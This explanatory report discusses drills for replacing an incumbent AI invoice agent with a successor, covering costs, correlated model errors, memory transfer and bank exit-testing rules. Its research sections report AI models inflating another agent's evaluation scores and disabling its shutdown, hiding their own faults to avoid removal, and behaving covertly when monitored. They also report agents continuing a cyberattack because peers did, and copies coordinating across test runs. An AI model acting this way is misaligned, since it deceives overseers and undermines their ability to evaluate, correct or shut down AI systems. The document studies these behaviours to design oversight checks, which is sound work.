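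The models in these tests could check a digital signature to confirm the request was genuine. In a version without signatures, Claude Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from 0 to 23 percent, which may be sensible caution. When the researchers hid fake requests to stop in files the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Claude Fable 5 for only one. A dishonest supplier could switch off an invoice agent that obeys every stop request it finds in a document, so the firm should give the agent a way to verify a real drill.

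### Models that protect other models

A successor may also be reluctant to expose the incumbent. Researchers at the University of California asked seven models to evaluate another AI agent or manage the files that contained it, when doing the job properly would lead to that agent's shutdown. Kahn reports that all seven sometimes protected the other agent, for example by inflating its scores. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with. Dawn Song, who led the research, said the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task, so DeepMind's explanation for the earlier results doesn't easily account for these.

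Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suggested that the models may have detected that the scenario was simulated, or that the researchers were treating odd behavior as loyalty. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not imply a motive.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports a replication with five of the models. Most of the effects went in the same direction as in the original study, but their sizes varied, and Gemini 3 Flash's results differed by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it ran that model again. A further test of four models replaced the other AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, so loyalty among AI systems is a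 poor explanation for their behavior.

A successor may write a more favorable report on the incumbent if it knows that a bad one will lead to the incumbent's deletion. A firm can reduce this risk by asking the successor only to process invoices and having clerks compare its decisions with the incumbent's.

### Would an expected successor make an agent more honest?

No published experiment appears to show that an AI agent reports more honestly when it expects a successor. SurvAIval comes closest, and its results aren't encouraging. Of the nine kinds of decision it tested, those where an agent had to report its own fault had the second-highest rate of self-preservation. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy's agent has to report that its dose checks were faulty, knowing that the report will lead to its removal or restriction. The Argentine officers faced nearly the opposite choice, because they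 would be replaced whatever they reported.

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether anyone would review the agent's decision, and found no significant effect on how often agents blocked the outcome. Findings on the effect of oversight differ across other studies they cite. Some models behave differently when told that nobody is monitoring them. But Hopman and colleagues found that, for one model and prompt, telling the agent a user would later read its spreadsheet raised covert misconduct by up to 25 percentage points.

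A direct test would give an agent a month of simulated invoices, let it discover that it had approved one wrongly, and then ask for its monthly report. Researchers would assign each run at random to one of three versions:

1. The agent expects to stay in the job.
2. It expects a successor that will handle only new invoices.
3. It expects a successor that will also recheck the old approvals.

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of replacement itself, and comparing the last two would show the effect of possible discovery. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, since an agent that reports every invoice as a mistake isn't being more honest. They would need about 390 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in honest reports from 50 to 60 percent. This would take much less time than waiting three years for a loan officer to rotate.

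Until somebody runs such a test, a firm should value rotation for what the successor finds and not count on it to improve the incumbent's behavior.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

A successor will find more of the incumbent's mistakes if it doesn't tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

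Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the successor from another supplier therefore doesn't guarantee independence. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

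These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. For a firm checking an incumbent's work, it matters more how often the successor is wrong in the same places. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure of this called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

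Here two models "agree" if both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement is what their accuracy would produce if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose the incumbent and the successor each judge 90 percent of invoices correctly. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91 percent of invoices, then

k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Both agents are then wrong on 5.5 percent of invoices, so the successor misses 55 percent of the incumbent's mistakes, although it gets only 10 percent of all invoices wrong.

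Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They used it to compare each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

They also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 percent to 41. This is another reason not to let the successor grade the incumbent.

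Both studies used models that were old by late 2026, and exam questions are a limited guide to invoice processing. But if the trend has continued, a firm that replaces one excellent model with another may get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

### Why a copy is a weak check

A second copy of the incumbent's model can still catch random slips. If the model misreads 5 percent of totals at random, two copies will both misread the same total only 0.25 percent of the time. But if the model always accepts a certain kind of false freight charge, the second copy will accept it too. Giving the copy different instructions or withholding the old notes may help, but only if the old instructions or notes caused the mistake.

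Copies may also cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a cyberattack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated with one another, and one reasoned that it should continue the attack because the others were doing so. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated with other agents across separate test runs. A successor that followed its predecessor's example in this way would not act as a check on it.

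For the same reason, one misbehaving copy casts doubt on the rest. When a bank dismisses a dishonest clerk, it learns little about the other clerks. Suppose a manufacturer runs copies of one model at ten factories. It thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a flaw which would give each copy a 50 percent chance of misbehaving within a year. Without the flaw, each copy has a 1 percent chance of misbehaving for some local reason, such as a bad note in its memory. If one copy misbehaves, the chance that the model has the flaw becomes

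(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34 percent.

The chance that any other copy will misbehave rises from about 1.5 percent to about 17 percent. The firm could give the same invoices to a fresh copy without the notes. If that copy misbehaves too, the old agent's notes are not the cause, and the firm may have to suspend all ten agents at once and give their work to a different model or to people.

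### What repeated drills can find

Suppose an independent successor has a 0.3 chance of noticing a particular concealment in any one drill. The chance that it goes unnoticed in all of four drills is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so the chance of finding it is about 0.76.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the successors share the blind spot that hides the problem, in which case none of them will notice it. Four drills then find the problem with probability 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38. More drills cannot raise this above 0.5.

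| Number of drills | Independent successors | 50% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

A shared blind spot also limits how much drills that find nothing can reassure a firm. If the firm initially sees a 10 percent chance that the agent is hiding something, four clean drills with independent successors reduce that to 2.6 percent. With a 50 percent chance of a shared blind spot, four clean drills reduce it only to 6.4 percent, and no number of clean drills can bring it below 5.3 percent.

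Using two different models as successors raises the limit. If each has its own separate 50 percent chance of the blind spot, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one can see the problem. Two drills with each model would find it with probability

1 − (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7²)² ≈ 0.44.

This is only a little better than 0.38, so most of the benefit comes after the first four drills. If the two models tend to share blind spots, the limit will be between 50 and 75 percent.

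The 0.3 and the 50 percent are invented, but a firm can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap by planting known errors in test invoices. Suppose it plants 200, of which the incumbent misses 40 and the successor misses 30. If their mistakes were unrelated, both models would miss about 6 of the same errors. If both miss 20 of the same errors, the successor catches 85 percent of all 200 but only half of the 40 that the incumbent missed. The second figure is the better measure of the successor's value as a check on the incumbent.

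Planted errors can't represent a problem that nobody at the firm has thought of, or one that the incumbent is hiding. To find those problems, the firm also needs outside evidence that doesn't depend on either model's judgment, such as suppliers' statements of what they have received.

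## A substitution drill for an invoice-processing agent, worked through

The manufacturer in this example and its figures are fictional. Its AI agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices every working day, matching each one to an order and either paying it or referring it to one of six clerks. An outside company supplies the language model and also stores the agent's memory, so the manufacturer could lose both at once. The manufacturer wants to know what losing both would cost and whether that cost is growing.

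### Four versions of the agent on the same invoices

The firm begins with a shadow run, in which other agents process copies of the invoices while the incumbent does the real work. No money moves, so mistakes cost almost nothing. The firm compares four versions of the agent by the share of invoices each handles without needing a correction:

| | With the agent's memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
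| Incumbent's model | 96% | 88% |
| Different model | 92% | 80% |

Removing the memory alone costs 8 percentage points, and changing the model alone costs 4. Doing both costs 16, which is 4 more than the two separate losses combined. These extra points may look like knowledge stored in a form that only the incumbent can use well. In fact, the different model gains more from the notes than the incumbent does:

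(92 − 80) − (96 − 88) = 12 − 8 = 4 points.

The most likely explanation is that the incumbent's model can infer some of what is in the notes, while the different model needs to read it.

Notes in a private shorthand would tend to make this figure negative. If the different model handled only 84 percent of invoices with the memory, the notes would be worth 4 points to it and 8 to the incumbent, so half of their value would depend on the incumbent's model. A positive figure doesn't rule out shorthand, because a weaker model has more to gain from any notes. To check, the firm could have the different model write its own notes from the original invoices and see whether it does better with those, the comparison Goyal and Ray used.

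*Memory Transfer Learning* reports real figures for the same four-way comparison, averaged over three sets of programming tasks. GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 51.5 to 54.3 percent when it used memories it had written itself. The same memories raised DeepSeek V3.2's rate from 48.6 to 50.1 percent, a gain of 1.5 points compared with GPT-5-mini's 2.8. This suggests that the memories worked better for the model that wrote them, but a difference of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance.

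The manufacturer needs a large sample for the same reason. With 1,000 separate invoices for each version, the margin of error on the extra 4 points would be about 3.8 points. A week's 5,000 invoices would reduce it to 1.7, and giving all four versions the same invoices should reduce it further. Goyal and Ray found that a model's accuracy on a quick check of 20 questions differed from its accuracy on the other 140 by about 10 points on average. They recommend such a check for rejecting bad candidates but not for approving good ones.

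The firm should also count how many invoices each version refers to the clerks, because a successor that refers every unusual invoice would make few mistakes but save little work. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that memory from one set of questions often made an agent more cautious on another set without reliably improving its decisions.

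### Ten days with the successor in charge

A shadow run can't reveal work that nobody has listed or show how clerks and suppliers react to the change. The firm therefore follows it with a live swap, in which the replacement model takes over all 1,000 invoices a day. The replacement model starts without the old agent's memory, because the firm would lose that too in a sudden break with its AI vendor.

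The swap lasts ten working days and includes a month-end. A shorter one could miss problems that build up slowly. *Model Migration as Database Migration* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineering article, warns that a model change can look fine on the first day and fail on the tenth. Its example is a customer support agent whose answers change format in the second week.

The clerks know the month of the drill but not the date. The agent gets no warning and no time to write handover notes, because the firm wants to measure the effect of a sudden loss. The maternity leaves in Chile showed that advance notice changes the work done before an absence.

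On the first morning, the firm suspends the incumbent's credentials and scheduled jobs. It also blocks the incumbent from editing its memory and saves a copy where the incumbent can't reach it. Otherwise the incumbent might delete notes or leave instructions for its successor, and the firm couldn't then examine the memory as it was on an ordinary day.

Payments in progress need special care. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes that the customer's own system should keep the record of approvals and actions, so that the record survives a change of agent. Suppose the incumbent sends a payment and the connection fails before the bank confirms it. The customer's system marks the payment's result as unknown and blocks any possible duplicate, even one with a new reference number, until somebody has checked with the bank. This is only a design so far, and it can't guarantee that the bank processes each request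 exactly once. The firm would need the same precaution when the drill ends, because the incumbent then takes over the successor's unfinished payments.

The clerks are the fallback, but each can process only about 100 invoices a day by hand, so together they could handle 600 of the 1,000. If the successor failed completely, the firm would have to bring back the incumbent, which it couldn't do after a real break with the supplier. The firm should record this dependence on the incumbent as a finding even if the successor does well.

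The stopping rule depends on how many corrections the clerks can make. Each takes about 12 minutes, so six clerks can make 240 in an eight-hour day. The firm expects about 200 on the first day, and if that estimate is right, the number would rarely exceed 240 by chance. The firm ends the drill if more than 240 corrections are needed in a day or if a payment reaches the wrong account. As at Netflix, limiting the damage also limits what the firm can learn, but a drill that ends early still shows that the replacement would cost more than expected.

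### From corrections to dollars

A correction costs $6 of a clerk's time. On the first day, the successor needs 160 more corrections than the incumbent would, so the firm loses

160 × $6 = $960.

Suppose this daily loss halves every 10 working days as the successor writes its own notes and the clerks get used to it. The total until the loss disappears is

L = first-day loss × half-life / ln 2 = $960 × 10 / 0.693 ≈ $13,850,

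where ln 2, about 0.693, is the natural logarithm of 2. The firm also spends $20,000 on setup, which covers a contract, a security review and connecting the successor to the payment system. The replacement cost, *R = H + L*, is therefore about $33,850.

The shadow run shows how much of the lost output comes from losing the memory. If recovery is equally fast in each case, the figures are:

| What the firm loses | First-day loss | Output lost until recovery |
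|---|---|---|
| Model only | $240 | $3,500 |
| Memory only | $480 | $6,900 |
| Both | $960 | $13,850 |

Keeping its own copy of the memory would cost the firm very little and would reduce the cost of losing the supplier by about $10,400. This would probably be the first fix to make after the drill.

To see whether the agent is becoming entrenched, the firm repeats the drill after six months and again after twelve. It uses the same successor model each time, without any notes from earlier drills, and makes no repairs in between. The first-day loss stays at $960, but recovery gets slower:

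| Drill | Half-life of the loss | Output lost | Including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 days | $13,850 | $33,850 |
| Six months later | 15 days | $20,800 | $40,800 |
| Twelve months later | 22 days | $30,500 | $50,500 |

The output that the firm would lose has more than doubled in a year. A firm that looked only at the successor's first day would have seen no change. (The firm has already paid some of the setup cost for this particular successor, but it would have to pay again for one it had never used.)

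These totals are less certain than they look, because each drill ends before the successor has recovered. By the end of the tenth day, the successor would still need about 80 extra corrections a day in the first drill, 101 in the second and 117 in the third. Daily counts typically vary by about 11 through chance alone, so the firm should estimate the half-life from all ten days. Even then, it has to assume that recovery continues at the same rate after the drill.

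Some of the gap may be permanent. If the different model always handled 2 percent fewer invoices correctly, the extra corrections would cost $120 a day, or about $30,000 over 250 working days. The firm should report this cost of using a weaker agent separately from the cost of changing over.

### How often to repeat the drill

Frequent drills are expensive, but the firm grows more dependent on its agent during long gaps between them. To balance the two, let *D* be the cost of a drill, *λ* the monthly chance that the firm suddenly has to replace its agent, and *g* the monthly growth in replacement cost. Assume the growth is steady and the firm fixes every problem found in each drill. The extra replacement cost is then zero just after a drill and *gt* after *t* months.

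If the firm runs a drill every *T* months, the expected extra cost over one interval is the sum of *λgt* from 0 to *T*, which is *λgT²/2*. Adding the cost of the drill and dividing by *T* gives an average monthly cost of

C(T) = D/T + λgT/2.

The first part falls as the interval gets longer and the second part rises. Setting the slope, −D/T² + λg/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2D / (λg)).

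A repeat of the ten-day drill costs about $14,000, of which $6,900 is for extra corrections and the rest for staff time and fees. Let the chance of a forced replacement be 2 percent a month, or about 21 percent a year. Suppose also that replacement cost grows by $20,000 a month. This might be true of a company with about fourteen factories like this one, all using the same model, where a drill at one factory reveals the repairs that all of them need. Then

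T = √(2 × 14,000 / (0.02 × 20,000)) = √70 ≈ 8.4 months.

The company doesn't need to be precise. A drill once a year would raise its average monthly cost by only 7 percent, from about $3,350 to $3,570.

For a single factory, the formula gives a very different interval, about 32 months, because the replacement cost grew by about $16,650 in a year, or $1,400 a month. If preparing for a forced replacement were the only benefit, a live drill every six months would waste money. A shadow run that cost $1,000 and led to the same repairs would be worth repeating every eight or nine months, although it would miss work that nobody had listed.

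Assuming steady growth may be too optimistic. In the example, the lost output rose by $6,900 in the first six months and $9,700 in the next six. When growth speeds up, the last months before a drill are the most expensive, so the company should shorten the interval. If monthly growth started at $20,000 after each drill and rose by $4,000 every month, the best interval would fall from 8.4 months to about 6.2.

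The assumption about repairs matters even more. Accurately measuring the firm's dependence on the agent saves nothing in a real replacement unless the firm acts on the results.

The chance of replacement is hard to estimate because AI systems change so quickly. Box's *The Half-Life of Our Agent Infrastructure Is Now Months* describes how the document-storage company went through five designs for its agents between 2024 and early 2026. A firm that changes models this often can measure the cost of each real change and may not need a separate drill, just as Google doesn't need to take Chubby down deliberately in a quarter when it has already had enough outages.

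### Objections to the drill

One objection is that the firm should spend the money on making the agent easier to replace. Presidio, a technology company that advises businesses on AI, suggests a "portability score", the share of workflows that keep producing the same output after a change of model without anyone rewriting them. It says a firm can get a rough estimate without changing anything, by taking one workflow and listing what it would have to rebuild. The author's own score rose from about 30 percent to over 90 in a year, though this is one person's setup and Presidio sells workshops on the subject. Still, the list takes very little effort to make and the manufacturer should make it first, although it will include only the dependence that somebody already knows about.

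Drills may also get cheaper, because the setup cost should fall if AI takes over the work of switching, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts. Computing is already a small part of the total. In Goyal and Ray's experiment, successfully rebuilding notes from the original records cost a median of about 76 cents per history. Later rebuilding may not be necessary. In *MIGRO*, each new model that inherited its predecessor's memory avoided the 740 runs needed to rebuild that memory. The clerks' time is harder to save, since somebody has to judge whether the successor is right.

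Errors during the drill are a more serious objection. The successor would cause about 1,150 extra corrections over the ten days, and the clerks would be so busy that they might miss other mistakes. The firm could hold every payment for a day, require a clerk's approval for large sums and changes of bank account, and check 50 randomly chosen payments a day. Suppliers would notice the delay, so the firm should ask them afterward whether the drill caused any problems. If even a few wrong payments would be unacceptable, a shadow run is the better choice.

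A live drill also gives a second supplier access to invoices, prices and bank details. Majid argues that accepting a new supplier should not automatically give it access to confidential data, and that the customer should decide on access separately. The manufacturer could run the successor on its own computers, or use a supplier that already holds the same data. Removing the bank details would protect them, but then the successor couldn't spot a fraudulent change of account, so the drill would no longer test the whole job.

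Ten days is too short for rare tasks. A drill on random dates has about a 16 percent chance of including a task that comes up on one working day each quarter, and about a 4 percent chance of including one that comes up once a year. The firm can add old examples of such tasks to the shadow run. tianpan.co's *Model Deprecation Is a Systems Migration* (2026) recommends a permanent set of 50 to 200 test cases that includes rare ones, with a review by somebody who didn't write the agent's instructions. These tests still can't cover rare tasks that the firm has forgotten.

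The hardest problem to prevent may be staged drills. Managers whose bonuses depend on a good result can choose a quiet week, give the successor extra help or postpone difficult invoices. The firm should choose the dates at random, subject to the month-end requirement, and set the measures of success beforehand. Someone outside the payments department should check the results, including the number of postponed invoices. The best sign that a drill is worthwhile is a list of problems that the firm has fixed before the next one, and drills that never find any problems may be too easy.

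### What financial regulators already require

European and British regulators expect banks to test their plans for leaving important suppliers. These rules don't apply to a manufacturer, but they mean that much of the drill is already familiar to some organizations.

Article 28 of the European Union's *DORA regulation* (2022) requires an exit plan for each outside digital service that supports a financial company's critical or important functions. The company must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service to clients. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. Exit plans must also be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically."

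An AI agent from an outside supplier that approves a bank's payments would probably come under this rule. But Article 28 doesn't say how often to test the exit plan, and it doesn't explicitly require a live replacement. The rule is also about leaving suppliers, and a bank that runs an open model on its own computers has no supplier to leave, even if the agent has become very hard to replace.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, is more specific in *SS2/21*. For each material outsourcing arrangement, the PRA expects a bank to plan separately for an orderly exit and for a "stressed" one, such as one caused by the supplier's insolvency, and to test the stressed exit plan "as far as possible." The bank should define a successful exit by measurable criteria such as cost, time and functionality, and update the plan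 with what it learns from tests. It should also manage any risks the test itself creates, such as data theft.

A drill like the manufacturer's would fit these expectations well. The expectations may not cover every AI model, because the PRA lists "off-the-shelf" machine learning models among the purchases that may not count as outsourcing. If such a purchase is material, the PRA expects controls as strong as those for outsourcing with similar risks, though not necessarily the same controls. An updated version, the PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026), takes effect on March 18, 2027. The PRA's *PS7/26*, which introduced the update, also covers what firms must report about their outside suppliers.

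Law firms interpret such rules as calling for real tests. *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (Jones Day, 2025), which covers European Central Bank (ECB) guidance, advises banks to have someone independent verify that their exit strategies are feasible. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the ECB are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of rapid advances in AI.

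Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2026), examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. It found that some relied heavily on one company for several uses of AI, and that few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would replace a critical AI supplier. APRA now expects them to consider whether substitution is credible and feasible. In *APRA's AI letter* (2026), MinterEllison advised its clients to test their substitution and fallback plans.

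Some banks may be unable to take even the first step of a drill. In *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Crosman (2026) reports that a study by the company Wolters Kluwer found most banks unprepared to stop or report an AI model that had gone wrong.

### Existing proposals for AI drills

The closest published proposal is *Swappable LLM Provider*, a sample requirement from arc42, a project that provides templates for documenting software. It covers an assistant built on a commercial language model. Approving a new supplier may take at most 15 person-days. Moving live traffic to an approved supplier may take at most 3 person-days and must be complete within 2 working days. If the new supplier fails within 14 days, the old one must be back within 15 minutes. Switching effort and recovery must be "measured in a drill, not estimated." The drill sends live traffic to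 the alternative supplier and then switches back.

arc42 also requires at least 200 test cases, with at least 20 for each type of task. The new model may score at most 5 percentage points below the incumbent on any type. That limit is too strict for the smallest groups, because one extra mistake in 20 cases already changes the score by 5 points. A good successor could fail through bad luck, and a worse one could pass. The manufacturer would need several hundred cases of each important type to apply such a limit reliably.

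The requirement covers most of the handover work, *H*, but not the output lost while a successor learns undocumented exceptions. An assistant with no year-old memory might not have any such exceptions. Still, a company that kept the work log from every drill could see whether switching was taking longer each time.

Other tools and procedures cover smaller parts of the problem. Bernstein's *Provider availability* documents agent software with a "failover drill" command, which simulates the loss of each supplier in turn and checks whether the next one is available. This can reveal an expired password or a broken connection, but it doesn't test whether the successor can process invoices correctly. GitLab's *Model Migration Process* describes how the software company replaces models that suppliers are about to retire. Teams try candidate models on the affected features and aim to finish at least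 two to four weeks before the old model disappears. The procedure prepares GitLab for retirements that suppliers announce, but it doesn't rehearse a sudden loss.

No organization appears to have published the results of repeatedly replacing an established AI agent to see whether its replacement cost was rising. Companies may have run such drills and kept the results private because they would reveal which suppliers the companies can't easily leave. A company could publish the half-life of its losses for each drill without naming the supplier or disclosing any invoices.
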